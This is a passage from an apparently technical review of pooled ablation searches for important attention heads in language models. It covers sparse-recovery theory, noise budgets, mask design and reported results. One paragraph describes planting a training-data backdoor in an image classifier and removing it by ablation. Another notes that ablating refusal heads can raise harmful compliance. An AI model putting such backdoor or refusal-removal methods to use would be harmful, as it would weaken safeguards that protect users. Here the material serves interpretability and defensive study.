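Finally, the errors must be independent of the masks. Sampling error may come close to this, but errors from interactions don't, because they depend on which heads a mask removes together. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) found signs of this problem in *ProxySPEX*, where they hid random parts of a model's input, such as words or sentences, and tried to predict its output. The Lasso's predictions stopped improving as they added masks, while those from a method that models interactions kept improving. More data averages out independent noise but doesn't remove the error from leaving out interactions.

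### Why these numbers do not transfer to real masks

A Gaussian design includes every head in every evaluation, with positive and negative weights. An ablation mask can only switch heads off, and switching off too many breaks the model. Bair and colleagues used 100 or 200 masks that each ablated 1 to 5% of heads, so each head was ablated in only about two to ten evaluations.

When heads are ablated this rarely, some can be impossible to tell apart. For mathematics in Llama 3.1 8B, Bair and colleagues used 100 masks of about 20 heads, so each head was in about two masks. There are 4,950 possible pairs of masks. If each of the 1,024 heads is assigned a pair at random, about 190 share their pair with at least one other head, and no analysis of the scores can separate heads with the same pair. The chance that at least one of five important heads shares its pair is about 64%. A designer could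 avoid this by giving every head a different pair. Bair and colleagues also suggest a lower limit of 100 masks that each ablate 1% of the heads, because each head is then measured once. At that setting, the ten or so heads in a mask are always ablated together, so the scores can identify which group matters but not which head. None of their final settings went that low.

Two theoretical papers examine designs in which most entries of Φ are zero. Omidiran and Wainwright (2008), in *High-dimensional subset recovery in noise*, proved that the Lasso keeps the same threshold for any fixed share of non-zero entries, and even for a share that shrinks slowly. Their theorem applies to ablation only if the number of measurements that include each component grows without limit. They also showed that without this growth, no method can be sure of success if the effects stay the same size.

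The argument for the second result begins with an experimenter who already knows the effect of every head except one. The masks containing that head would still give only a few noisy readings of its effect. If the effect is as large as the noise in one reading, the average of two readings has the wrong sign about 8% of the time, and the average of ten has the wrong sign less than 0.1% of the time.

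Wang, Wainwright and Ramchandran (2008), in *Information-theoretic limits on sparse signal recovery*, derived lower limits on the number of measurements needed, whatever the method of analysis. The limits depend on the average number of relevant components per measurement, which is the share of components included times k. If this average is large, leaving out most components barely increases the number of measurements needed. If it is close to zero, the number needed rises sharply. For five relevant heads and masks of 1 to 5%, the average is between 0.05 and 0.25. The table applies their formulas to five heads among 1,024, each with an effect five times the size of the noise.

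| Share of heads in each measurement | Heads per measurement | Measurements with none of the five | Minimum number of measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,024 | 0% | 12 |
| 5% | 51 | 77% | 22 |
| 2% | 20 | 90% | 48 |
| 1% | 10 | 95% | 86 |

Wang and colleagues study designs that give the included components random Gaussian weights instead of a plain 1, so these figures are only a guide. They do show why sparse masks require more tests, since at 2%, nine masks in ten contain none of the heads the experimenter is looking for. The figures are also minimums, so a practical method such as the Lasso may need considerably more tests.

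None of these theorems covers the procedure that researchers use on language models, as the researchers acknowledge. Bair and colleagues write that the efficiency of compressed sensing "informally motivates" their approach. Butler and colleagues call the bounds "not directly applicable" but a useful heuristic. The heuristic depends heavily on the assumed sparsity. Butler and colleagues assumed that the number of important inputs grows in proportion to the number of inputs, and used at least 2N log₂ N masks. For 1,024 components, that rule would give 20,480 masks, whereas k ln(N/k) with k = 5 gives 27. The theory explains why a search with 100 or 200 masks could work, but experiments are needed to show whether it does.

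### A few large effects among many small ones

The calculations so far set the effect of every irrelevant head to exactly zero. In a real model, most heads probably have a small effect. When Bair and colleagues ablated five random heads in Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on GSM8K fell by 6.0 points on average, with a standard deviation of 5.8.

Compressed sensing has a guarantee for this case too. If Φ has the restricted isometry property with a small enough δ, the error of the smallest-total solution is at most

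C₀ ‖x − x_k‖₁ / √k + C₁η,

where x_k keeps only the k largest effects, η measures the noise, and C₀ and C₁ are constants. The error here is the square root of the summed squared errors over all components. If x is exactly sparse, the first term vanishes. Otherwise the bound rises with the total of all the small effects.

That total can be large when there are a thousand heads. Suppose five heads have effects of 10 points each and the other 1,019 have effects of 0.1 points each. The small effects total 102 points, and dividing by √5 gives 46. The five large effects have a combined size of only 22 on the same scale (the square root of 5 × 10²). Even with C₀ = 1, the bound would allow an error about twice the combined size of the five effects the search is trying to find.

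The worst case is much too pessimistic if the small effects are unrelated to each other. A mask of 20 heads contains about 20 small effects. If their signs are random, they typically add up to about 0.1 × √20, or 0.4 points, which hardly obscures an effect of 10 points. If they are all harmful, they lower the score by about the same amount under every mask of the same size, and the fitted constant absorbs most of that drop.

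The GSM8K result suggests larger background effects than this. If effects add up and the spread of 5.8 points reflects real differences between heads, accuracy would vary by about 12 points between masks of 20 random heads. In the same model, ablating the top mathematics head alone lowered accuracy by 28 points. A head that strong should still stand out after a few masks, but a head with a 5-point effect could easily go undetected.

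When sparsity is only approximate, every head has some effect, so there is no exact set of relevant heads to recover. A search can only aim to find the few with the largest effects. If the fifth- and sixth-largest effects are nearly equal, the top five will change from run to run even when the method is working well.

### Choosing masks as the results come in

Arias-Castro and colleagues prove that an experimenter cannot always do much better by concentrating later masks on the heads that look promising, and they call the contrary belief a "folk theorem". They compared schemes by mean squared error, for measurements with arbitrary weights but a limit on the sum of the squared weights in each one. A scheme that found the relevant components with half of its measurements and used the other half to measure only those could cut the error roughly a hundredfold for five components among 1,024.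 But for the hardest effect sizes, the measurements have run out by the time the experimenter has worked out which components matter, so no adaptive scheme can beat a random fixed design by more than a constant times a logarithmic factor.

Their lower limit also applies to ablation masks after rescaling, because a mask of at most 20 heads is subject to a limit of the same kind. With 100 such masks for 1,024 heads, and every relevant effect 0.7 times the noise, the expected number of wrongly classified heads is at least half the number of relevant ones, however the experimenter chooses each mask. Once effects exceed about 1.4 times the noise, the limit no longer rules out success.

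Adaptivity helps more when effects are large. Arias-Castro and colleagues simulated a search for one relevant component among 512, using 64 adaptive measurements to find it and 64 more to measure its effect. Above a critical effect size, the error fell rapidly towards the level achievable if the location were known from the start. Adaptive and fixed designs needed effects of about the same size to find the component, so most of the gain from adaptivity was in measuring the effect afterwards.

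Haupt, Castro and Nowak (2010), in *Distilled Sensing*, reached a more optimistic conclusion for a different procedure. Their method measures every component separately but crudely, discards those with negative readings, and measures the rest again more precisely. Each round removes about half of the irrelevant components and few of the relevant ones, provided that the relevant effects are positive. Distilled sensing can locate the relevant components even if their effects grow arbitrarily slowly with the number of components, N, whereas a fixed design with the same total precision can do so reliably only if the effects grow like √(log N). For five relevant components among 1,024, the asymptotic formula puts the fixed design's threshold at about 3.3 times the noise.

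The results are compatible, even though Haupt and colleagues call their gains "dramatic" and Arias-Castro and colleagues call the gains from adaptivity "minimal". A factor of √(log N) in effect size is a factor of log N in squared error, the only improvement that the lower limit allows. *Adaptive sensing performance lower bounds for sparse signal detection and support estimation* (2012), which studies the limits of the same setting, describes the gains from adaptivity as significant "sometimes (but not always)".

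In an ablation search, distilled sensing would save test questions but not evaluations. It takes about 2N measurements for N heads, or roughly 2,000 for Llama 3.1 8B, which is twice as many as ablating each head once. An experimenter could try every head on a few questions, drop the half that look harmless, and use the remaining questions on the heads that are left.

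## Noise, dilution and how many components to disable at once

A large pool lets each evaluation cover many components, but the other members of the pool can hide the one that matters. Laboratories that pool blood samples call this problem dilution, because uninfected blood thins an infected sample until the test can no longer detect the infection.

### Dilution in blood tests

*Bayesian group testing regression with a shape-free dilution curve* (Yang and Hong, 2026) gives examples of dilution causing pooled tests to miss infections. In one Covid-19 study, the test's estimated sensitivity (the share of infected pools it detected) fell from 93% with pools of 5 to 91% with pools of 10 and 81% with pools of 50. In a hepatitis E study of 10,141 blood donations, individual testing found 17 positive donations, but testing in pools of 96 found only 8.

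Hwang, who devised the splitting scheme described earlier, was the first to model dilution, in 1976, according to *Correlation Improves Group Testing* (2021). One formula for it appears in *Semi-Quantitative Group Testing for Efficient and Accurate qPCR Screening of Pathogens* (2023). If a share p of people are infected, the probability that an infected pool of g samples tests positive is

p / (1 − (1 − p)^(g^d)),

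where d measures the strength of dilution. At d = 0 the test detects every infected pool. At d = 1 a pool tests positive no more often than a single person would, so pooling gains nothing.

*Pooled testing of traced contacts under superspreading dynamics* uses Burns and Mauro's model, in which the chance of a positive result depends on the share of the pool that is infected. If the test is perfect on single samples, a pool of g samples, s of them infected, tests positive with probability (s/g)^d. For a rare infection, with one infected sample in the pool, both formulas give about 1/g^d. Setting d to 0.05 gives 92%, 89% and 82% for pools of 5, 10 and 50, close to the Covid-19 figures. Other models use S-shaped curves, such as the probit curve in *A methodology for deriving the sensitivity of pooled testing*.

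Yang and Hong also prove that pooled results alone cannot distinguish a common infection that the test often misses from a rarer one that it detects well. In their simulated hepatitis E survey, ignoring dilution nearly halved the estimated odds of infection. Similarly, if a pooled search of a language model misses some important heads, a behaviour will seem to depend on fewer heads than it does.

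### How a pool of heads differs

The concentration in a blood pool is the average of its members' concentrations, so pooling dilutes each sample. Ablating a head removes its whole output however many other heads are in the mask, so its effect isn't diluted, and the effects of the ablated heads add up, at least roughly. But ablating the other heads also does damage, which varies from mask to mask and can hide the effect of one head or push the score to its minimum.

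Yes-or-no readings also tend to produce false positives. Background damage makes a harmless mask look as though it contains an important head, whereas dilution causes the opposite error by making an infected pool look clean. Aldridge and colleagues describe a model of false positives called addition noise, in which a pool with no positive items still tests positive with a fixed probability. For ablation, that probability would have to rise with the size of the mask.

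### Universal heads

Ablating one head is sometimes enough to push the score to its floor. Bair and colleagues call a head universal if ablating it damages many unrelated tasks. They found three in Llama 3.1 8B: L0H31, L1H29 and L1H31, where the numbers give the layer and the head, counting from zero. The table shows how many points the model loses on GSM8K, the programming test MBPP, the biology part of WMDP and the swearing score when each head is ablated.

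| Head ablated | GSM8K | MBPP | WMDP biology | Swearing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (score of the intact model) | 78.5 | 58.4 | 72.5 | 100 |
| L0H31 | −9.1 | −25.6 | −1.5 | −12.5 |
| L1H29 | −77.3 | −58.4 | −47.4 | −0.3 |
| L1H31 | −77.2 | −13.6 | +0.1 | −16.7 |

Without L1H29, the model often repeats one sentence of its reasoning on GSM8K and answers every MBPP question with the same function for checking prime numbers. Its score on WMDP biology falls to 25%, which is chance, so a careless search for hazardous knowledge could easily return this head. The name "universal" is not strictly accurate, though, because disabling L1H29 barely affects swearing and disabling L1H31 doesn't reduce the WMDP biology score.

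Five of the six models that Bair and colleagues studied have such heads, all in the first two layers. L0H31 attends overwhelmingly to the token that marks the start of the text, and Bair and colleagues suggest that it may help create attention sinks, a pattern in which heads direct most of their attention to the first token. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports a similar problem in the Pythia models. Many of the heads with the largest effects were attention sinks, and the researchers discarded them before looking for interpretable heads.

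If each mask ablates a random share p of the heads, the chance that it contains at least one of the three universal heads is 1 − (1 − p)³. That is 6% when p is 2%, 14% when p is 5% and 27% when p is 10%. It is 42% when p is one sixth, the recommended share for five positives under the yes-or-no theory.

On GSM8K, L1H29 and L1H31 are the only heads that take the score to its floor when disabled. With 100 masks at 2%, each head is disabled in about two masks, so these two heads push about four masks to the floor, hiding the effects of any other heads disabled in them. A given mathematics head has an 8% chance of losing at least one of its two readings this way, and the chance that at least one of five such heads does is about a third. A regression can often trace the collapse to the universal heads, but it can't recover the lost readings. Bair and colleagues remove universal heads from their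 final lists. Leaving them on in every mask would also save the readings. In this model, finding them first would take 64 evaluations, one for each head in the first two layers.

Other heads can dominate a pool's result on a particular test. *HeadMem* (2026) ablated 23 random sets of 16 heads in Llama 3.1 8B and measured how well the model retrieved information from long texts. The five lowest-scoring sets were the only ones that contained either of two heads in layer 8. Six other heads from the random sets each lowered the score by at most 0.78 points when ablated.

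Some neurons are just as critical, but random masks are less likely to expose them. In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) made language models with up to 72 billion parameters collapse by ablating as few as three neurons. When they asked a 70-billion-parameter model for the capital of France, the probability of "Paris" was 74% after they ablated one neuron and 46% after two, but only 0.0005% after three. A single universal head can ruin any mask that includes it, whereas only about one in 8,000 random masks of 5% of the neurons would include all three neurons.

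### A noise budget

For mathematics in Llama 3.1 8B, Bair and colleagues used 100 masks at 2%, each scored on 100 questions. A rough calculation shows what a search with these settings can detect.

The first source of noise is the limited number of questions. At 78.5% accuracy, the standard error is

√(0.785 × 0.215 / 100) = 0.041, or about 4 points.

The second is the background damage from the other heads in the mask. If effects are independent and add up, the spread of 5.8 points for five random heads implies 5.8 × √4, or about 12 points, for twenty. The two sources combine to

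√(4.1² + 11.6²) ≈ 12.3 points per mask.

Averaging a head's two readings reduces the error to 12.3/√2, or 8.7 points.

The search then picks the largest of 1,024 estimates, some of which will be large by chance. The largest of 1,024 independent normal errors is, on average, about 3.2 standard deviations, which here is 28 points. The strongest mathematics head also has an effect of 28 points, so it would only tie with the irrelevant head that has the largest error. The search would miss a head with a 5-point effect, because nearly 300 irrelevant heads would appear to have larger effects. In practice, Bair and colleagues' searches with 100 masks recovered one of the top two heads on average, roughly as this calculation would suggest.

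Among other simplifications, the calculation treats each mask's score as if it came from a fresh set of questions, but all the masks are tested on the same ones. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) divides noise into data noise, which comes from the choice of questions, and prediction noise, which comes from randomness in the answers. Using the same questions cancels much of the data noise. On HumanEval, a programming test with 164 questions, the standard error of the difference between two models is about 6 points with separate questions and 4 with shared ones. Also averaging many answers to each question reduces it to 1 or 2 points. Shared questions therefore make masks easier to compare, but the heads that a search finds may still be specific to those questions.

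The errors are also unlikely to follow a normal distribution. The *HeadMem* result suggests that a few heads cause much of the background damage, in which case most masks are less noisy than budgeted and a few are far noisier. The Lasso can attribute some of those large effects to the right heads, after which they no longer count as noise. The budget also leaves out L1H29 and L1H31, which would add a spread of about 15 points until the regression accounted for them.

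The background figure may be too high. Ablating five random heads lowers GSM8K accuracy by 6.0 points on average, so ablating 50 should lower it by about 60 points if the effects add up. But *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) reports that ablating 50 random heads in the same model lowered accuracy by only 6 points on the English part of MGSM, a multilingual set of school mathematics problems. If there were no background damage, two readings would leave an error of 2.9 points, and the largest estimate due to chance would be about 9 points. The 28-point head would then be easy to find, but the 5-point head would still be hidden by noise.

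### Choosing the size of a mask

Larger masks test each head more often, but they also bring in more background damage. In the noise budget these two effects almost cancel. With M masks, N heads, a sampling error of s and a spread of τ points per head, the error in one head's estimate is roughly

√(s²/(pM) + Nτ²/M).

The second term does not depend on p, the share of heads ablated. With τ = 2.6 points (5.8/√5) and 100 masks, that term alone gives an error of 8.3 points. Changing p cannot bring the error below that level, but adding masks can.

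| Share ablated | Heads per mask | Readings per head | Noise per mask (points) | Error per head (points) | Masks with a universal head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 1 | 9 | 9.2 | 3% |
| 2% | 20 | 2 | 12 | 8.7 | 6% |
| 5% | 51 | 5 | 19 | 8.5 | 14% |
| 10% | 102 | 10 | 27 | 8.4 | 27% |

Raising the share of heads disabled from 2% to 10% barely reduces the error, while more than four times as many masks contain a universal head. The larger masks also bring the score closer to its floor. Bair and colleagues tried shares of up to 10% and kept the one whose top five heads did the most damage when ablated. The share they kept was never above 5%.

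How much damage a model can take depends on the task. Ablating 50 random heads lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score by 6 points in English and by 34 points in Swahili, where its baseline was 48. In Qwen 2.5 7B, ablating 50 random heads lowered the English score from 33.6 to 16.4. A mask size that works for one behaviour may therefore be far too large for another that the model performs less reliably.

Researchers can also reduce background damage by using more masks with fewer heads in each. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) describes a main run with 256 masks of 32 heads and a follow-up with 1,024 masks of 8 heads. In a model with 1,024 heads, both designs ablate each head eight times. The smaller masks should halve the background noise, but the follow-up takes as many evaluations as ablating every head separately.

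Much larger masks can work under different conditions. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models*, ablated 75% of the heads in each mask to find which ones carry information from an image into a model's answer. In every model, a linear fit explained more than 77% of the variance in the results of unseen masks on average. Masks that removed more than half the heads also gave better rankings than smaller ones, which Kim and colleagues attribute to heads compensating for each other when only a few are missing.

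But their ablation was much gentler, replacing only the image information reaching a head with averages from other images, so the head could still process text. They also measured the model's raw output for the correct word instead of its accuracy, and they used 10,000 masks for each image, about ten times the number of heads in their main model. Their result therefore doesn't show that a search could save evaluations by zeroing most of a model's heads.

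Mask size also affects what an estimate means. *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (2024) compares linear models of an image classifier fitted with 5% and with 10% of its components ablated. Each linear model predicted best when the share of components ablated was close to the share used to fit it. An estimate from 5% masks therefore describes the effect of ablating a head when other components are also ablated, which may differ from the effect of ablating that head alone.

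### Better masks and better scores

The simplest way to build masks is to include each head independently with a fixed probability, which Bair and colleagues call Bernoulli sampling. With 100 masks at 2%, each head has a 13% chance of never being ablated, so about 136 of the 1,024 heads would have no readings. If five heads are important, there is a 51% chance that at least one of them is never ablated. Balanced masks, which Bair and colleagues call stratified, ablate every head about equally often.

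In a comparison on Llama 3.1 8B, disabling the five heads found by a balanced search with 100 masks lowered GSM8K accuracy by 48.4 points, compared with 39.5 points for a Bernoulli search with 200 masks. The balanced search also did better on MBPP and rhyming when both searches used the same number of masks. The two tied on swearing, but the balanced search needed 200 masks and the Bernoulli search needed 400.

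An experimenter can also use more masks with fewer questions each, keeping the total number of answers the same. According to the noise budget, 100 masks with 100 questions each give an error of 8.7 points per head, 200 masks with 50 questions give 6.5, and 400 masks with 25 questions give 5.0. Keeping 100 masks and asking 400 questions under each would quadruple the number of answers but only reduce the error to 8.3. If background damage is smaller than the budget assumes, extra masks help less, but they still reduce the error at least as much as extra questions. However, 25 questions may not represent the behaviour well.

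Repeated scoring is more useful once there is a shortlist. In Scarlett's scheme, the rounds that correct mistakes include several tests of each candidate alone. In an ablation search, testing the top 20 heads separately on 500 questions each would take 10,000 answers, as many as the original search. The standard error would be about 1.8 points, with no background damage from other heads. That is enough to detect most 5-point effects, but under the noise budget a head with a 5-point effect has only about a 7% chance of making the shortlist, compared with 88% for a head with a 28-point effect.

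Continuous scores such as log-probability stay informative when accuracy is at its floor or ceiling, and they can also reduce noise. *Signal and Noise* (2025) compares accuracy-type scores with bits per byte, the negative log-probability of the correct answer divided by its length. Switching to bits per byte raised the signal-to-noise ratio from 1.2 to 7.0 on GSM8K and from 2.0 to 41.8 on MBPP. These ratios come from comparing different language models, so the gain may differ for ablated versions of one model.

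Log-probability has no lower bound, so one extremely low score can dominate a least-squares fit. When Qin and colleagues ablated five neurons in Llama 3 8B, the probability the model gave to each correct token fell on average by a factor of about 136,000. An experimenter would need to cap scores that extreme or discard the masks that produced them.

### Noise in safety scores

Safety scores are often noisier than accuracy on mathematics, partly because the behaviour they measure may be rare. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave 876 harmful prompts to Llama 3.1 8B at various settings. A judge model classed 83.1% of the replies as refusals, 10.9% as partial answers and 5.9% as full compliance. With 100 prompts, a full-compliance rate of 5.9% would have a standard error of 2.4 percentage points. Ablating a head that causes half of the compliance would lower the rate by only 3 points,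 which is barely more than the standard error. If the behaviour occurs in 1% of replies, there is a 37% chance that 100 prompts won't produce it, in which case no ablation can lower the measured rate.

The heads that sustain refusal are easier to look for in this respect, because removing them can raise compliance from 6% to almost 100%. For a rare behaviour, an experimenter can choose prompts that provoke it, as Bair and colleagues did for swearing, but their search used only 6 of the 12 swearing prompts. The drop in swearing after ablating the top five heads had a standard deviation across runs of 16 to 30 points in four of the six models, compared with 4 to 9 points for GSM8K.

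Random sampling of outputs adds more noise. A model's temperature setting controls how randomly it chooses words. At temperature 0, the model always picks the most likely token, yet Larsen found that 5.1% of prompts still received different labels across five runs of Llama 3.1 8B. This was probably due to rounding differences in the hardware and inconsistent judging. At temperature 1, the figure was 23.6%. Larsen recommends one reply per prompt at temperature 0 and three or more at higher temperatures. Temperature 0 requires fewer replies and produces less noise, but it can hide a behaviour that appears in only a small share of sampled replies.

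The judge makes mistakes too. Larsen's two judge models agreed on 89.1% of replies, but two judges who assigned the same mix of labels at random would have agreed on about 71%. False alarms matter most when the behaviour is rare. If 5.9% of replies comply and a judge wrongly flags 5% of the others, nearly half of the flagged replies are mistakes.

Ablation can also make judge errors depend on the mask. Compliance in Larsen's tests was lowest at temperature 1, possibly because incoherent replies didn't address the request. A mask that garbles a model's output could make it look safer for the same reason. A search for heads that cause harmful compliance might then return universal heads, and a search for refusal heads might miss a real one because the model was too damaged to comply. Scoring each mask on harmless requests as well would reveal this damage, but would require generating and judging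 more replies.

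## Experiments that ablate attention heads in pools

Researchers first fitted linear models to pooled ablations to test how well these models predict the effect of removing many components at once. Later searches for attention heads use the same idea to reduce the number of evaluations.

### Linear models of random ablations

In 2024, Harshay Shah, Andrew Ilyas and Aleksander Mądry introduced COAR (component attribution via regression) in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*. COAR ablates a random share of a model's components, records the output on one example, and repeats this many times. A linear regression then gives every component a score, and the sum of a set's scores predicts the effect of ablating that set.

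They checked these predictions against new random ablations. In GPT-2, they treated 64,512 weight vectors as components and ran 200,000 ablations, each removing 2.5% of the components. On short stories, the predicted and actual outputs had an average correlation of 0.85. The correlation was 0.66 for Phi-2, a larger model, when it answered yes-or-no questions about a passage.

Measuring each component alone gave worse predictions than COAR. When 5% of an image classifier's 22,720 components were ablated together, the sum of their separately measured effects correlated with the outcome at 0.34, compared with 0.65 for COAR. An effect measured in one pool can therefore predict the results of other pools better than an effect measured in isolation. But COAR used about three ablations for every component of GPT-2, whereas a one-at-a-time search uses one.

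The researchers also used COAR to find the components behind a backdoor, a hidden trigger that an attacker plants through the training data. They added a blue square to half of the airplane pictures used to train an image classifier. Adding the square to test pictures then cut accuracy from 89% to 37%. They compared component scores on ten pairs of pictures, with and without the square, and ablated the 25 components (about 1%) that the comparison identified. Accuracy on pictures with the square rose to 84%, and accuracy on clean pictures changed by less than a point. An auditor looking for an unknown backdoor could not make this comparison, because the researchers had to know the trigger to create the pairs.

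AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) tested pooled searches on language models with up to 12 billion parameters. Its "Subsampling" method puts components into pools at random, then estimates each component's effect by subtracting the average result of the pools without it from the average of those with it. "Blocks", which resembles Dorfman's scheme, tests fixed groups and then examines the members of the groups with the largest effects. "Hierarchical" repeats the grouping at several levels, much like binary splitting. All three methods assume that effects approximately add up. They did better than testing every component in random order, but worse than estimates based on gradients.

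### The search step by step

Bair and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, used sparsity to get by with fewer masks than heads. They studied six models, ranging from Llama 3.2 1B with 512 heads to Qwen 2.5 14B with 1,920. (They list 32 layers and 512 heads for Qwen 2.5 3B as well, which must be a slip, because their search returned heads in layers 32 and 33. Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026), in *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?*, give that model 36 layers and 576 heads.)

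The procedure works like this:

1. Choose a score and a small sample of prompts. For mathematics and code, the samples were 100 questions from GSM8K and 100 from MBPP. For rhyming, the sample was 50 of the 113 prompts that the researchers had written.
2. Choose how many masks to use and what share of the heads each will ablate, then build balanced masks.
3. Score the model under every mask.
4. Fit the Lasso to get a coefficient for each head.
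5. Rank the heads from the most negative coefficient upwards, leave out universal heads, and keep the first five.
6. Ablate those five heads together on the same sample of prompts. Repeat steps 2 to 5 with other mask settings, and keep the setting whose five heads do the most damage.
7. Ablate the final five heads and score the model on the full test sets, including general benchmarks.

The chosen settings use 100 or 200 masks, not counting the trial runs in step 6. That step scores each list only by the damage from ablating all its heads together, so it can select a list with two important heads and three irrelevant ones.

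### Damage from the top five heads

The table gives each model's intact score and the number of points it lost when the researchers ablated its top five heads. The figures after ± are standard deviations across runs with different random seeds.

| Model | GSM8K, intact | Fall | MBPP, intact | Fall | Rhyming, intact | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.5 | 40.6 ± 6.8 | 58.4 | 11.7 ± 3.8 | 65.5 | 18.3 ± 4.5 |
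| Llama 3.2 3B | 65.7 | 40.8 ± 6.5 | 46.2 | 10.4 ± 5.9 | 67.3 | 20.1 ± 16.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 32.9 | 22.8 ± 6.9 | 32.2 | 6.9 ± 1.1 | 41.6 | 32.7 ± 7.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 45.8 | 23.3 ± 4.7 | 36.0 | 36.0 ± 0.0 | 56.6 | 30.1 ± 10.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 82.6 | 60.5 ± 4.4 | 37.6 | 34.9 ± 4.1 | 38.9 | 27.7 ± 10.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 63.5 | 31.7 ± 9.2 | 53.6 | 49.0 ± 4.3 | 29.2 | 17.4 ± 1.3 |

Ablating five attention heads, about half a percent of the heads in Llama 3.1 8B, halved the model's score on school mathematics. Bair and colleagues write in a plain-language summary that mathematical performance "collapses", which is a little strong, since the model still solved about 38% of the problems. Coding performance in the Qwen models came closer to collapsing. Qwen 2.5 14B wrote no correct programs in any run without its top five coding heads.

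Ablating random heads does far less damage. In Llama 3.1 8B, ablating five random heads lowered the score by 6.0 points on GSM8K and only 1.2 ± 2.3 on MBPP. As on GSM8K, the ablation method made little difference on Arithmetic, a set of short calculations. Ablating the GSM8K heads lowered the Arithmetic score by 60.2 points with zero ablation and 55.4 with mean ablation. The random-head test covered only this model and did not include rhyming, where results often vary widely between runs.

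To check that the damage was specific, Bair and colleagues averaged the scores on four general benchmarks of common sense, reading, science and academic knowledge. Ablating the mathematics heads lowered this average by 0.2 to 1.3 points, depending on the model. Ablating the coding or rhyming heads lowered it by up to 3.7 points.

The general benchmarks score the likelihood a model assigns to each of a few listed answers, whereas GSM8K, MBPP and rhyming require the model to write its own text. Ablating heads that the model needs for writing coherent text could therefore lower all three scores while barely affecting the general average. This can't explain the mathematics result in Llama 3.1 8B, because Arithmetic also uses listed answers and its score fell even further than GSM8K's.

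The results for Qwen 2.5 7B are less clear, and some of the heads on its lists may not be specific to one task. One head in the first layer, L0H25, is on both the mathematics list and the rhyming list. Ablating the model's coding heads lowered its score on HellaSwag, the common-sense benchmark, from 80.4 to 71.3, a drop that is less visible in the four-benchmark average.

Bair and colleagues also conclude that larger models localize their capabilities more strongly, because ablating five heads lowers their scores by more points. But larger models usually have more points to lose. As a share of the intact score, the GSM8K loss in the Llama models fell as model size increased, from 69% at 1 billion parameters to 62% at 3 billion and 52% at 8 billion.

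### Transfer between datasets

If the search finds heads used for mathematics in general, not just for GSM8K, ablating them should also lower scores on other mathematical tasks. This happens in Llama 3.1 8B, where ablating the heads found with Arithmetic lowers the Arithmetic score by 67.2 points and the GSM8K score by 37.2. Ablating the heads found with GSM8K itself lowers the GSM8K score only slightly more. Two heads, L16H21 and L15H13, are in the top five for both datasets. In Llama 3.2 3B, ablating the GSM8K heads likewise lowers the Arithmetic score from 68.3 to 14.7.

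The transfer fails in Llama 3.2 1B. Ablating the GSM8K heads cut the model's GSM8K score by more than two-thirds but lowered its Arithmetic score only from 51.7 to 49.7. The top five heads for the two datasets do not overlap. In this model, the smallest, the search may have found heads that help with word problems or with long answers.

The results for code follow a similar pattern. In Llama 3.1 8B, ablating the heads found with MBPP lowers the HumanEval score by 15.9 ± 4.3 points, more than it lowers the MBPP score. The HumanEval drops in the 3B and 1B models are 4.0 and 2.0 points. Ablating five random heads in the 8B model lowers the score by 2.7 points, so the 1B result could easily be chance.

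### How the damage compares with exhaustive searches

Bair and colleagues compared their method on Llama 3.1 8B with two exhaustive searches, the one-at-a-time search and the greedy search. The greedy search repeats the one-at-a-time search after removing each head it selects. The last row of the table gives the averages over repeated runs from the main results.

| Search | Evaluations | Fall on GSM8K | Fall on MBPP | Fall on rhyming |
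|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 5,120 | 55.4 | 20.0 | 59.3 |
| One at a time | 1,024 | 47.9 | 17.0 | 43.4 |
| Bernoulli masks | 100 or 200 | 39.5 | 9.4 | 28.3 |
| Balanced masks, run used for the comparison | 100 or 200 | 48.4 | 16.0 | 34.5 |
| Balanced masks, average of repeated runs | 100 or 200 | 40.6 | 11.7 | 18.3 |

On each of the three tasks, the comparison uses a run of the balanced pooled search that did better than average. These runs nearly match the one-at-a-time search on mathematics and code. The average pooled run did 85% as much damage as the one-at-a-time search on GSM8K, 69% on MBPP and 42% on rhyming. The one-at-a-time searches have no repeated runs, so their figures may also be unusually high or low. Still, the pooled search seems to do only a little less damage than the one-at-a-time search on mathematics, but much less on rhyming.

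### How many of the important heads the search finds

The damage from ablating a list of heads shows whether the list contains some important heads, but not whether it contains all of them. To test completeness, Bair and colleagues treated the one-at-a-time ranking for GSM8K as correct and measured recall, the share of its top heads that the pooled search also ranked at the top. They averaged recall over three runs for each number of masks.

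| Masks | Fall on GSM8K | Recall of the top 2 | Recall of the top 5 | Recall of the top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40.6 ± 6.8 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| 200 | 44.1 ± 10.3 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| 300 | 52.4 ± 3.9 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.27 |

Picking five heads at random would give a recall of about 0.005, so the masks provide a lot of information. But across the three runs with 300 masks, the top-five lists contained only 8 of a possible 15 correct heads. The top-ten lists also contained 8, out of a possible 30, so the longer lists added no correct heads.

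Bair and colleagues explain the low recall by saying that only two heads matter much. Ablating just L16H21 and L15H13 lowers GSM8K accuracy by 35 points. The differences among the remaining heads are small, so two searches can easily rank different heads third, fourth and fifth.

Even the exhaustive searches differ in their lower-ranked heads. The greedy and one-at-a-time lists share three of their five heads on GSM8K, two on rhyming and one on MBPP. Recall measured against a single ranking therefore makes the pooled search look worse than it is. Ablating the five heads it found with 300 masks did more damage on average than ablating the top five from the one-at-a-time ranking, although the two sets shared only about half their heads.

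But the explanation doesn't account for the misses among the two strongest heads. If all three 100-mask runs had found both, the top-five comparison would have had at least six matches, and it had only five. At least one run therefore left one of the two heads off its list.

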